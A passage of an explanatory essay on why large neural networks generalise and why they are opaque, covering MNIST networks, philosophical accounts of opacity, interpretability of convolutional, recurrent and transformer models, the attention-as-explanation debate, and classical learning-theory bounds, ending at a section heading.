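# The opacity of deep learning models and the missing theory of why large networks generalise

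## What generalisation and opacity mean

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs from examples. An engineer chooses a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, and an automatic procedure changes those values until the function gives good answers on the examples. These programs classify medical images, predict the shapes of proteins and run chatbots, and they often work very well on cases that were not among the examples. Nobody has an accepted theory of why the procedure produces functions that work on new cases, and nobody can fully describe what one of the larger functions does between its input and its output. Beisbart (2026) mentions both gaps in a single sentence of *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People often confuse the two problems, and distinguishing them requires some vocabulary.

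### A network that reads digits

*Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the first chapter of Michael Nielsen's online textbook, describes a small network that takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Its input is 784 numbers, each recording how dark one pixel is. These numbers go to a middle ("hidden") layer of 15 simple units, or neurons, whose outputs go to ten output neurons, one for each digit. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and one further number, its bias, and passes the total $z$ through a smooth S-shaped curve, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which gives a value between 0 and 1. The network's answer is the digit whose output neuron has the highest value.

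The network has $784 \times 15 + 15 \times 10$ weights and 25 biases, which makes 11,935 adjustable values, or parameters. If $\theta$ denotes all of them together, the network is a function $f(x;\theta)$ of the image $x$. A different $\theta$ usually gives a different function.

Training needs a score for how badly a given $\theta$ does. This score is the loss. Nielsen uses the average squared distance between the network's ten outputs and the correct ones:

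$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert y_i - f(x_i;\theta)\rVert^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images and $y_i$ is a list with a 1 in the place of the correct digit and 0 everywhere else. We use the squared distance instead of the number of wrong answers because it changes smoothly with the weights, so we can work out which way to adjust each weight. A tiny change to one weight usually leaves the number of wrong answers the same.

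Gradient descent uses that hint. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter went up a little, and the procedure moves every parameter a small step the other way:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training starts from random values and repeats the step many times. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of images. Nothing in the rule refers to loops or strokes, or to images outside the training set.

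The network is meant to read images that were not used to train it. A network generalises when it performs well on such examples. Nielsen's examples come from MNIST, a public collection with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images that are kept out of training. Training error is the share of training images the network gets wrong, and test error is the share of test images it gets wrong. A 74-line program of this design gets over 96 per cent of digits right.

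Theorists state the same thing for an unlimited supply of new examples from some distribution $\mathcal{P}$. If $\ell$ is the error on one example, the generalisation gap is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{P}}\big[\ell(f(x;\theta),y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i;\theta),y_i)$$

that is, the error on new examples minus the error on the training examples. Nobody can compute the left-hand term exactly, but a test set estimates it well. With 10,000 independent images and an error near 4 per cent, the standard error of the estimate is about a fifth of a percentage point. So whether a network generalises to images like these is a matter of routine measurement. The missing theory concerns why it does.

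### Fitting too well

The gap between training and test accuracy widens when training images are scarce. *Experiment 1*, a page of online study notes, tracks a digit-recognition network trained on a reduced version of MNIST. Its accuracy reached 100 per cent on the training images but never passed 82.27 per cent on the test images, a gap of nearly 18 points. A later chapter of Nielsen's book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* shows a similar pattern over time. The training loss kept falling smoothly, while test accuracy rose to just under 82 per cent in the first 200 passes through the data and then improved more slowly. This is overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not hold for others.

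The study notes' comparison of the result to memorising is only partly right. A table that stored every training image with its label and returned "0" for anything else would also score 100 per cent in training, but it would be right on only about one in ten new digits. A network that scores 82 per cent on new digits has overfitted, but it has also generalised a great deal.

A network is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to fit the training data in many different ways, including by memorising it. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes networks with hundreds of millions or billions of parameters, far more than the number of their training examples, which classical theory would expect to generalise poorly. They can fit even randomly assigned labels perfectly, yet they still do well on real data. For such a network, the training loss cannot distinguish a good classifier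 from one that, like the table, only memorises, since both fit the training data. The method's inductive bias has to favour the good one. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. (It is unrelated to the bias of a neuron.) Part of it can come from the network's design, as in convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detector all over an image. Part of it may come from gradient descent itself, without anyone having written it into the loss, and researchers call this implicit bias.

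MNIST's test set is more data of the same kind as its training set. The 250 people who wrote the test digits wrote none of the training digits, which makes the test fairer than one using new digits from the same writers. But both groups were a mixture of US Census Bureau employees and high school students, and the images have the same size and format. In much of Europe people cross their sevens and give their ones a long upstroke, so the MNIST test error would be a poor guide to a network's performance on European envelopes. A difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. In the formula above, the shift replaces $\mathcal{P}$ with another distribution, and a small gap under the old one guarantees nothing under the new one. The puzzle about overparameterised networks arises even without a shift, so solving it might leave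 performance in new circumstances as uncertain as before.

### Two questions

Nielsen asks why ten output neurons work better than four for recognising digits, when four are enough to encode all ten digits in binary. He justifies using ten by noting that people tried both and ten worked better. He then offers a plausible explanation, that each hidden neuron may detect a fragment of a digit, such as one part of the outline of a zero, and the output neurons add up the fragments. The bits of a binary code have no such simple relation to shapes. But Nielsen concedes that nothing forces the network to work this way. Somebody would have to examine the weights of that particular network to find out.

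The opacity question is what a particular trained network computes. This is different from the generalisation question of why training produces networks that do well on new examples.

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, gives an argument that helps to show why opacity and generalisation differ. Random initialisation could, with a tiny but nonzero probability, produce exactly the same parameters as training. The two networks would be identical and therefore equally hard to read, so how a network got its parameters is irrelevant to its opacity. But the generalisation question is entirely about how the network got its parameters. For the randomly initialised network, the only question would be how improbable those parameters were.

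Suppose researchers fully decoded a digit classifier large enough to memorise its training set, and found stroke detectors feeding into digit detectors. They would know what the classifier computes and could see that its method should work on new digits. But they would not know why gradient descent produced stroke detectors when a memorised table would have made the training loss just as low.

The reverse case, a method with a good theory whose individual classifications are still hard to follow, already exists, at least among simpler methods. Naive Bayes, an old technique, can sort film reviews into positive and negative by recording how often each word occurs in either kind and combining the evidence word by word. Anyone can recompute any of its parameters from the training data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) recall in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that classical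 theory gave simple learning systems clean guarantees of how well they generalise. But Søgaard points out that a Naive Bayes model with millions of parameters is still opaque. One can explain its classification of a 50-word review by saying that four positive words outweighed two negative ones, but as reviews get longer, the list of words that matter becomes too long for anyone to keep in mind.

Søgaard draws a slightly different distinction. He calls a network inference-opaque when experts cannot tell by inspecting it why it gives an output for an input, which is close to the opacity question. He calls it training-opaque when they cannot tell how its parameters came from its training data. A network with only two parameters is easy to read but still training-opaque, because each value may depend on the order in which thousands or millions of examples arrived, and typically nobody kept a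 record. A complete record would show how the parameters came about, but it would not answer the generalisation question, because knowing every step that led to one result does not explain why such steps generally lead to good results.

### Kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's widely cited 2016 article distinguishes three kinds of opacity. A company may keep its model secret, in which case disclosure would help. A person affected by the model may lack the expertise to read code or mathematics, in which case education or an expert adviser would help. Or the scale and character of the computation may prevent even the experts who built the system from understanding it, despite their full access to it. Only this third kind is specific to methods such as deep learning, and neither disclosure nor education removes it.

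Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, described a similar problem in computer simulation. He called a process epistemically opaque relative to a person X at a time t if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at t. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know them all. The definition is deliberately relative, so a process may be opaque to a user but not to its designer, or opaque this year but not next. Boge and Paul Grünke later added a further level, fundamental opacity, for processes whose relevant elements no one can know.

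The digit network shows a problem with the definition. Classifying one image takes 11,910 multiplications. At ten seconds each, a person could check them all in about 33 hours and would then know every element of the process, but she might still have no idea why the network classified the image as a 3 and not an 8. Beisbart (2021) makes the general objection in *Opacity thought through*, writing about simulations. If we divide the process into a few large steps, scientists may well know them all, and the process is not opaque. If we divide it into single additions, it is doubtful that each of them is relevant. He proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. This account is better for neural networks because it makes opacity a matter of degree and requires reasons that a person can follow, which a complete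 list of multiplications does not supply.

Søgaard tested five possible reasons why deep networks are hard to understand by taking a model that people can read, such as a small decision tree, and adding one property at a time. Only size made the model unreadable. Continuous values, nonlinear functions, hidden variables without an assigned meaning, and training in small batches did not. He hypothesises that no small model is inference-opaque, but admits that he has no proof. The test relies heavily on intuitions about what counts as readable, and a million parameters that interact are surely harder to understand than a million that can be considered separately, as Søgaard partly grants. Still, his result explains why modest compression helps so little. Some methods can remove 19 of every 20 parameters with only a small loss of performance, but a network that starts with a million parameters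 would still have 50,000.

All these accounts refer in some way to what people can understand. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the limits of the people studying it. If he is right, giving people better training or greater intelligence would not be enough to remove it.

Simon and colleagues seem at first to deny that deep learning is opaque. A network's designer knows its architecture, data, loss and update rule exactly, and researchers can record every weight, activation (the output of a neuron), gradient and loss value during training. Few sciences have such access to what they study. They write that the central challenge "is not *opacity*, but *complexity*", because the visible parts interact in ways that are hard to analyse.

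The disagreement with Burrell is mostly about words. Simon and colleagues use "opacity" to mean hidden information, and their "complexity" is close to the last of her three kinds of opacity. Humphreys borrows an image from the physicist Steven Weinberg that fits both accounts. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody could find the temperature or the turbulence in it without already having those concepts. Researchers can have the equivalent of that tape for a neural network, but they still need the concepts to interpret it. Only whoever holds the model and its training records has complete access. An outside auditor who can only send questions to a commercial system cannot measure what happens inside it, so for her the opacity of secrecy remains.

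### Where researchers divide

*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports that no single framework fully explains why overparameterised networks generalise well, and that researchers have tended to study the candidate mechanisms separately. Some researchers conclude that classical learning theory has failed for large networks and that the field needs new tools. Others reply that older ideas already explain the facts. Simon and colleagues expect a new theory resembling physics.

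Researchers also disagree about whether the useful inductive bias comes from the design of the network, gradient descent or the data, and even direct experiments have produced conflicting results. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) describes two earlier comparisons of gradient descent with "guess and check", which draws parameters at random until some fit the training data. Guessing generalised about as well as gradient descent in one comparison, but worse in the other, by Peleg and Hein.

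The dispute about opacity is over how much of a large model anyone can hope to understand, and whether a system that has proved reliable in tests deserves trust when nobody understands how it works.

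## Why transformers are harder to reason about than convolutional and recurrent networks

For most of the 2010s, engineers built image classifiers as convolutional networks and text models as recurrent networks. Current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Simon and colleagues write that in the era of large language models the mysteries of deep learning are arguably deeper than they were one or two decades ago. The older designs gave engineers a reason, before training, to expect generalisation in at least one respect, which transformers mostly do not. It is less clear that anyone could understand how the older networks worked after training.

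### One filter for every position

Nielsen's digit network connects each hidden neuron to all 784 pixels, with a separate weight for each. If every 3 in the training set sits in the middle of its image, the weights on the outer pixels learn nothing about 3s, and the network will probably misread a 3 in the corner.

A convolutional layer has far fewer weights, arranged in small grids called filters. For example, a layer might apply a filter with the weights −1 and 1 to a row of five pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. It places the filter over the first two pixels, multiplies each pixel by the weight above it and adds the products, then moves the filter one pixel along and repeats. The results are 0, 1, 0, −1. Most networks then replace negative numbers with zero, which leaves 0, 1, 0, 0. The 1 marks where the pixel values rise. If the strip of 1s in the input moves one pixel to the right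 (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), the output becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, so the mark also moves one place to the right.

On a real image the filters are two-dimensional, and each produces a feature map showing where its pattern occurs. Many networks then shrink these maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, a step called pooling. The next layer runs its filters over the shrunken maps, so later filters respond to combinations of patterns over wider areas.

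Each output depends only on a few neighbouring pixels (locality), and all positions share the same weights. A 5 by 5 filter moving across a 28 by 28 image yields 576 outputs from 25 weights. Separate weights from every pixel to every output would number 451,584. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes a convolutional network in just this way, as an ordinary network from which the designer has removed some parameters and forced others to be equal. The sharing makes a layer $f$ translation equivariant:

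$$f(Tx) = T f(x)$$

Here $T$ shifts an image by a whole number of pixels. Shifting the image and then applying the layer gives the same result as applying the layer and then shifting its output, except near the borders.

Before training a convolutional network, designers could therefore give a reason to expect it to generalise. An object's identity rarely depends on its position in the picture, so a network that learns to detect a stroke in one corner should also detect it elsewhere, and with shared weights it does. This argument doesn't require looking inside the trained network, but it covers only changes of position and doesn't explain why gradient descent finds useful filters at all.

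### What researchers saw inside the older networks

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote that there was "still little insight" into how convolutional networks worked. The year before, one such network had reached an error rate of 16.4 per cent on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, while the runner-up's rate was 26.1 per cent. Zeiler and Fergus trained a similar network to find out what activated its feature maps. They took one strong activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's steps in reverse back to the pixels. This produced a picture of the structure in the photograph that had caused the activation.

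Maps in the second layer responded to corners and edges, and maps in the third to textures such as mesh. Maps in the fourth layer responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and maps in the fifth to whole objects in varying poses. The visualisations showed that one fifth-layer map was responding to the grass in the background of photographs that had seemed to have nothing in common.

The pictures also revealed two flaws in the 2012 network. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse detail but little in between, and moving the filters four pixels at a time produced false patterns in the second layer. Zeiler and Fergus made the filters smaller and the steps shorter, and accuracy improved.

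They also slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how the classification changed. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian dog, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball was still visible, the network classified the image as "tennis ball". With a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer map responded to the lettering on the car, while the classification depended mostly on the wheel. So even a correct label for what a map responds to could be a poor guide to how the network classifies an image. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) adds that interpreting such pictures is subjective, since the method's inventors typically do it by eye.

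Recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In the simplest kind, the state after item $x_t$ is

$$h_t = \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1})$$

where tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The weights $W_x$ and $W_h$ are the same at every step, much as a filter is the same at every position. Everything the network retains about earlier items has to pass through $h_{t-1}$, so anyone who wants to know what it remembers knows where to look.

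The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds memory cells and updates them by the rule $c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The network computes the gates $f$ and $i$, which lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed new content $g$ from the current input and the previous state. A cell keeps its value when $f$ is 1 and $i$ is 0, and loses it when $f$ is 0.

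Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. One cell counted line length by starting each line at a high value and decaying with every character. Another switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for about 230 characters, although training passed gradients back over only 100. Karpathy et al. suspect that the cell developed on shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones. This is plausible because a cell that holds its value until the closing quotation mark works at any length, but that mechanism doesn't explain why training produced such a cell.

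They found several cells of this kind but did not account for the rest. They also said they struggled to explain why the gates in the first layer behaved differently from those in higher layers.

### A transformer layer with three tokens

A transformer handles all positions of a text at once. The text arrives as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token starts as a list of numbers, or vector. Three learned matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the layer compares its query with the keys of all positions and mixes their values accordingly. The formula of Vaswani and colleagues is

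$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query or key. $QK^T$ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops these scores from growing with the number of entries. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

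Take the phrase "river bank closed", with invented numbers and $d_k = 4$. Suppose the query for "bank" is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the keys of the three words are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the new vector for "bank" is

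$$0.67\,(1,0) + 0.24\,(0,1) + 0.09\,(1,1) = (0.76,\ 0.33)$$

Now replace "river" with "savings", whose key is (1, 0, −1, 0) and whose value is (−1, 0). Its dot product with the query is 0, and all the weights change:

| Phrase | Weight on first word | Weight on "bank" | Weight on "closed" | New vector for "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river bank closed | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | (0.76, 0.33) |
| savings bank closed | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | (0.00, 0.79) |

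Both rows use the same parameters. A convolutional filter three words wide would have combined the words with the same weights in both phrases.

The original transformer ran eight such operations, called attention heads, side by side in each layer, then passed each position's vector through the same small two-layer network. Transformers therefore share weights across positions too, but they drop locality, because a head can draw on any position even in the first layer. Shuffling the words also doesn't change the vector that attention computes for each one, so designers add a code for position to each token's vector.

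A transformer can process all positions in a sequence in parallel during training and connects any two of them directly, while a recurrent network has to work through the sequence step by step. These were the main reasons for the transformer's design, and they had little to do with making the network easier to understand.

An engineer can study a convolutional filter once and know what it will do to any image. A transformer computes its attention weights anew for each input, so reading them for one sentence gives little idea of what they will be for the next. The difference from older networks is only one of degree, however. The gates of an LSTM also depend on the input, and Zeiler and Fergus had to record, for each photograph, the position of the largest value in each pooling neighbourhood before they could run their convolutional network in reverse.

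### Attention weights as explanations

Because attention weights add up to 1 and each applies to a particular word, they look like reasons for the model's output. Vaswani and colleagues suggested in 2017 that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and noted that many heads seemed to follow the grammar of sentences. Other researchers were already using attention heat maps to show which words had led to a classification.

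In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged the use of attention weights to explain predictions. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different attention should lead to a different prediction. They tested LSTMs with a single attention layer on top. The average rank correlation between the attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.37 on film reviews, where 1 is perfect agreement, and around 0.1 on newsgroup posts. They also kept the rest of a trained network fixed and searched for very different attention weights that left its output almost unchanged. For one hostile review, the original attention put most weight on "waste". The network gave the same strongly negative score, 0.01, with another set of weights that stressed "was".

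In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but rejected the search for alternative weights. The network had learned its attention weights together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace had separated the two and chosen new weights for each review individually. When several hundred words feed a single yes-or-no score, more than one set of weights can nearly always produce the same score. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation".

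Their experiments support part of this. When they forced the attention to be equal on all words, performance on two news datasets barely fell, so those datasets could not be used to test claims about attention. They also gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. On medical records of possible diabetes, this network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.404 with equal weights. They then trained another network to make the same predictions with different attention, and the simpler network scored only 0.503 with the resulting weights. On the anaemia records, however, weights produced this way did as well as the originals.

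The learned weights therefore carry information about which words matter, but a heat map does not establish why the network gave a particular answer. One reason may be that the network mixes information between words before applying attention. In Jain and Wallace's comparison, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network without this mixing. An LSTM's state at the word "was" already contains information about the words around it, so a high weight on "was" may reflect a nearby word such as "waste".

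Both papers date from before transformers became dominant, and neither experiment used one. The mixing problem is presumably worse in a transformer, where every layer mixes positions again. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites a 2020 finding that attention in transformers focuses on syntactic structure, and treats this as contradicting Jain and Wallace. The finding contradicts them only in part, since a head can track grammar reliably without determining the output. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports a more useful result from Serrano and Smith, who removed words in order of supposed importance and measured how soon the decision flipped. Attention combined with its gradient, which measures how strongly the output depends on the attention, ranked the words better than attention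 alone.

### Structure that training has to supply

Images allow a direct test of what happens when designers leave out locality. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut photographs into square patches and fed them to an almost unmodified transformer as if they were words. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 rows of 14 patches. At the start of training, the position codes don't indicate that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1, so the network has to learn this from examples.

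The vision transformers needed a great many training images to make up for the structure that convolutional networks have built into their filters. After training on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, they scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of comparable size. With 303 million images from a private Google collection, the best of them reached 88.55 per cent on ImageNet, against 87.54 for a leading convolutional network, and used about a quarter of the computing time. In a more controlled comparison on subsets of the private collection, a small transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of similar computing cost when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million.

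Dosovitskiy and colleagues looked for spatial structure in the trained Vision Transformer. The network had learned similar position codes for patches that were close together or in the same row or column. In the lower layers, some attention heads drew only on nearby patches, much as convolutional filters do, while others drew on most of the image. Researchers found this locality by inspecting the network after training, whereas the design of a convolutional network specifies it in advance.

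How much data a vision transformer needs depends partly on how it is trained, so the figures from 2020 are not fixed requirements. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) recounts how Touvron and colleagues soon challenged the claim that vision transformers need such large collections, using a training method meant to make more efficient use of data. Much also depends on augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. An engineer who trains on shifted and cropped copies still builds in the assumption that position does not matter, but does so through the data rather than the network's design.

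*An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) treats every pixel as a separate token, which removes even the small amount of locality that patches provide. These transformers did better than comparable ones with patches, so locality is evidently not necessary for good image recognition. Locality was the one clear reason that designers of convolutional networks could give in advance for expecting them to generalise, so something else must explain why the pixel transformer does.

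### How good the old intuitions were

Convolutional networks had already surprised the researchers who tried to interpret them. In December 2013, a month after Zeiler and Fergus released their pictures, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. The hierarchy of edges, textures and dog faces in those pictures gave no reason to expect these adversarial examples. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave convolutional networks pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The networks tended to go by texture and answer "elephant", although many researchers had assumed that the later layers recognised objects by shape, as people do.

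Even translation equivariance was less reliable than the design suggested. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) measured it in 410 trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The score is how fast a model's output changes as the image shifts slightly, often by less than a pixel, after allowing for any shift the output should show, so a perfectly equivariant model would score zero.

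The models with the best test accuracy also had the lowest equivariance error. Among models of equal accuracy, the convolutional ones had no significant advantage, and trained vision transformers were often more equivariant than convolutional networks. The main cause of equivariance error is aliasing. A grid of pixels cannot represent detail finer than its spacing. When a layer shrinks a map or replaces negative values with zero, it can create detail that is too fine for the grid. That detail reappears as a false coarse pattern, which does not move correctly when the image moves. The five-pixel example above does not show this problem because it shifts the strip by exactly one pixel.

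Blurring the maps before shrinking them, a known remedy, reduced the error, but larger models, more data and better training recipes reduced it more. Some of those recipes blend pairs of training images, which has no obvious connection with position. Wilson takes this as a sign that transformers have a soft preference for symmetries where convolutional networks have a hard rule. That may be right, but the survey compared models that differed in many ways, so it cannot separate the effect of the design from that of the data.

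Gruver and colleagues also found that both kinds of network became less equivariant, by similar amounts, on unfamiliar images such as microscope images of tissue and photographs of retinas. So an engineer who relied on the convolutional argument under distribution shift would have been no safer than one who used a transformer.

There is also little difference in performance left to explain. In 2020, vision transformers given enough data matched the results of convolutional networks with half to a quarter of the computation. Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that a newer convolutional design, given a very large dataset, matched the published results of vision transformers trained with comparable computation. For image classification, the choice between the designs seems to matter less than either side expected.

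### Design by trial and error

Transformers also contain parts that work for reasons nobody could give. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, changed the small network that follows attention in each layer. The standard version multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero and multiplies by a second matrix. His variants compute two products of the input and multiply them together entry by entry. One variant, SwiGLU, is

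$$\big(\text{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV\big)W_2, \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $W$, $V$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices and $\otimes$ is the entry-by-entry product. Shazeer reduced the width of the layer by a third so that the extra matrix would not add parameters. The loss on text kept out of training fell from 1.677 to 1.636 with SwiGLU and to 1.633 with a close relative, GEGLU. A variant that applied no curve at all before multiplying reached 1.648, about two-thirds of the best improvement, so most of the benefit appears to come from the multiplication itself. His conclusion offers no explanation for the variants' success: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

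*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) found the improvement again when it compared several of the variants with a standard transformer of equal size. GEGLU lowered the final loss from 1.865 to 1.807. One other variant lowered the loss but did worse on a question-answering task. By 2024, SwiGLU was the most widely used version in recent language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models*. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still calls the theoretical reasons for the improvement poorly understood and looks for them in how these layers change the course of training. A lower loss on new text can come from fitting any text faster or from a smaller generalisation gap, and if the reasons do lie in the course of training, faster fitting may matter more.

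Zeiler and Fergus complained in 2013 that without insight the development of better models "is reduced to trial-and-error", well before Shazeer's joke, which is often quoted as a sign that understanding has declined. Simon and colleagues repeat the complaint in 2026 about the field as a whole. But Zeiler and Fergus had a picture of a badly chosen filter that suggested how to fix it, while Shazeer's paper has tables of scores and no comparable picture.

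### Prompts and size

The digit network's parameters fix it to one task, but a language model can use the same parameters to produce a translation, a summary or a program, depending on the prompt. Suppose a prompt lists three English words, each followed by its French equivalent, and ends with a fourth English word. A capable model will usually continue with the French for that word. If the prompt pairs the words with their opposites instead, the model will usually give an opposite. The parameters don't change in either case. Researchers call this in-context learning. Wilson thinks that much of the mystery around deep learning is exaggerated, but counts in-context learning among the features that do set neural networks apart.

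In-context learning complicates the study of both generalisation and opacity. When a user invents a task in a prompt, it is unclear which training examples should count as examples of that task, so the generalisation gap has no obvious meaning. A researcher who has worked out what a model does under one prompt may have learned little about what it does under another. Recurrent networks also respond to context, but they have to compress it into a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer can access any earlier token that still fits in its input.

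Transformers are also harder to reason about because they are much larger. The largest LSTM setting in Karpathy's study had about 1.3 million parameters, while the vision transformers of 2020 had between 86 million and 632 million. Dosovitskiy and colleagues noted that some language models already had more than 100 billion, over 75,000 times as many as the LSTM. Some later models have several hundred billion.

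In Søgaard's experiments, size alone made a readable model unreadable, which suggests that much of the opacity people blame on transformers is due to their size. A recurrent network with 100 billion parameters would probably be no easier to follow. But architecture and size are hard to separate in practice, since the transformer's suitability for parallel training made models of this size feasible. Karpathy's three-layer LSTMs had at most 1,536 memory cells, so one person could look at each for a minute and finish within 26 hours. Nobody can do that with the internal units of a large language model, and many of those units respond to several unrelated features, so even a patient reader could not simply label them one by one.

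## The view that classical learning theory fails for large networks

The design of a convolutional network gives a reason to expect it to generalise, but only across positions in an image. Statistical learning theory, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1971, gives a reason that applies to any learner. If a learner can choose only from a limited set of functions, its test error must be close to its training error. Many researchers think this argument cannot explain why large neural networks generalise, because such networks can compute far too rich a set of functions.

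### The classical guarantee

Suppose an engineer, before seeing any data, picks one function to sort images into two classes. If the function is no better than guessing, its chance of classifying 20 out of 20 training images correctly is about one in a million, so a perfect score would be strong evidence that it works. But if a learner searches through a million useless functions and keeps the best one, it will probably find one with a perfect score, so the score is no evidence that the function works. With 200 images, a perfect score by luck would again be practically impossible, even among a million functions. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the number of training examples relative to the range of functions the learner can choose from.

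A network's weights can vary continuously, so nobody can count its functions. Theorists count the labellings they can produce instead. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) of a set $\mathcal{H}$ of two-class functions is the size of the largest collection of points that functions in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way:

$$\text{VC}(\mathcal{H}) = \max\{k : \text{for some } x_1,\dots,x_k,\ (h(x_1),\dots,h(x_k)) \text{ takes all } 2^k \text{ values as } h \text{ ranges over } \mathcal{H}\}$$

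Straight lines in a plane can divide three points into two classes in all eight possible ways, provided the points don't lie on one line. No set of four points can be divided in all sixteen ways, so straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3. A linear classifier with 20 inputs has a VC dimension of 21.

Rademacher complexity measures how well the functions can fit coin flips on the actual training inputs:

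$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(\mathcal{H}) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{s\in\{-1,+1\}^n}\ \max_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\ \frac{s_1h(x_1)+\dots+s_nh(x_n)}{n}$$

Each $s$ is one sequence of $n$ coin flips, written as +1 or −1, and each $h(x_i)$ is also +1 or −1. The product $s_ih(x_i)$ is 1 where the function matches the coin and −1 where it doesn't. The maximum is taken at the function in $\mathcal{H}$ that best matches the sequence, and dividing the outer sum by $2^n$ gives the average over all possible sequences. A set with only one function scores 0, because that function matches half the flips on average, while a set that contains an exact match for every sequence scores 1.

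One standard bound uses this number directly. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ training examples, every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$L(h) \;\le\; \hat{L}(h) + \hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(\mathcal{H}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $L(h)$ is the error rate on new examples and $\hat{L}(h)$ is the error rate on the training examples. The last term allows for an unrepresentative training set, and is about 0.02 for 60,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$. The middle term accounts for choosing $h$ from a set of classifiers. For a set with VC dimension $V$, it is at most $\sqrt{2V\ln(en/V)/n}$, or about 0.08 for the 20-input linear classifier. So with 99 per cent probability, the classifier's test error is at most 10 percentage points above its training error.

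This guarantee does not require a test set or any knowledge of the data's distribution or how the learner searches. It holds for every function in $\mathcal{H}$ at once, a property called uniform convergence, so it holds for whichever function the learner picks.

### Networks that fit random labels

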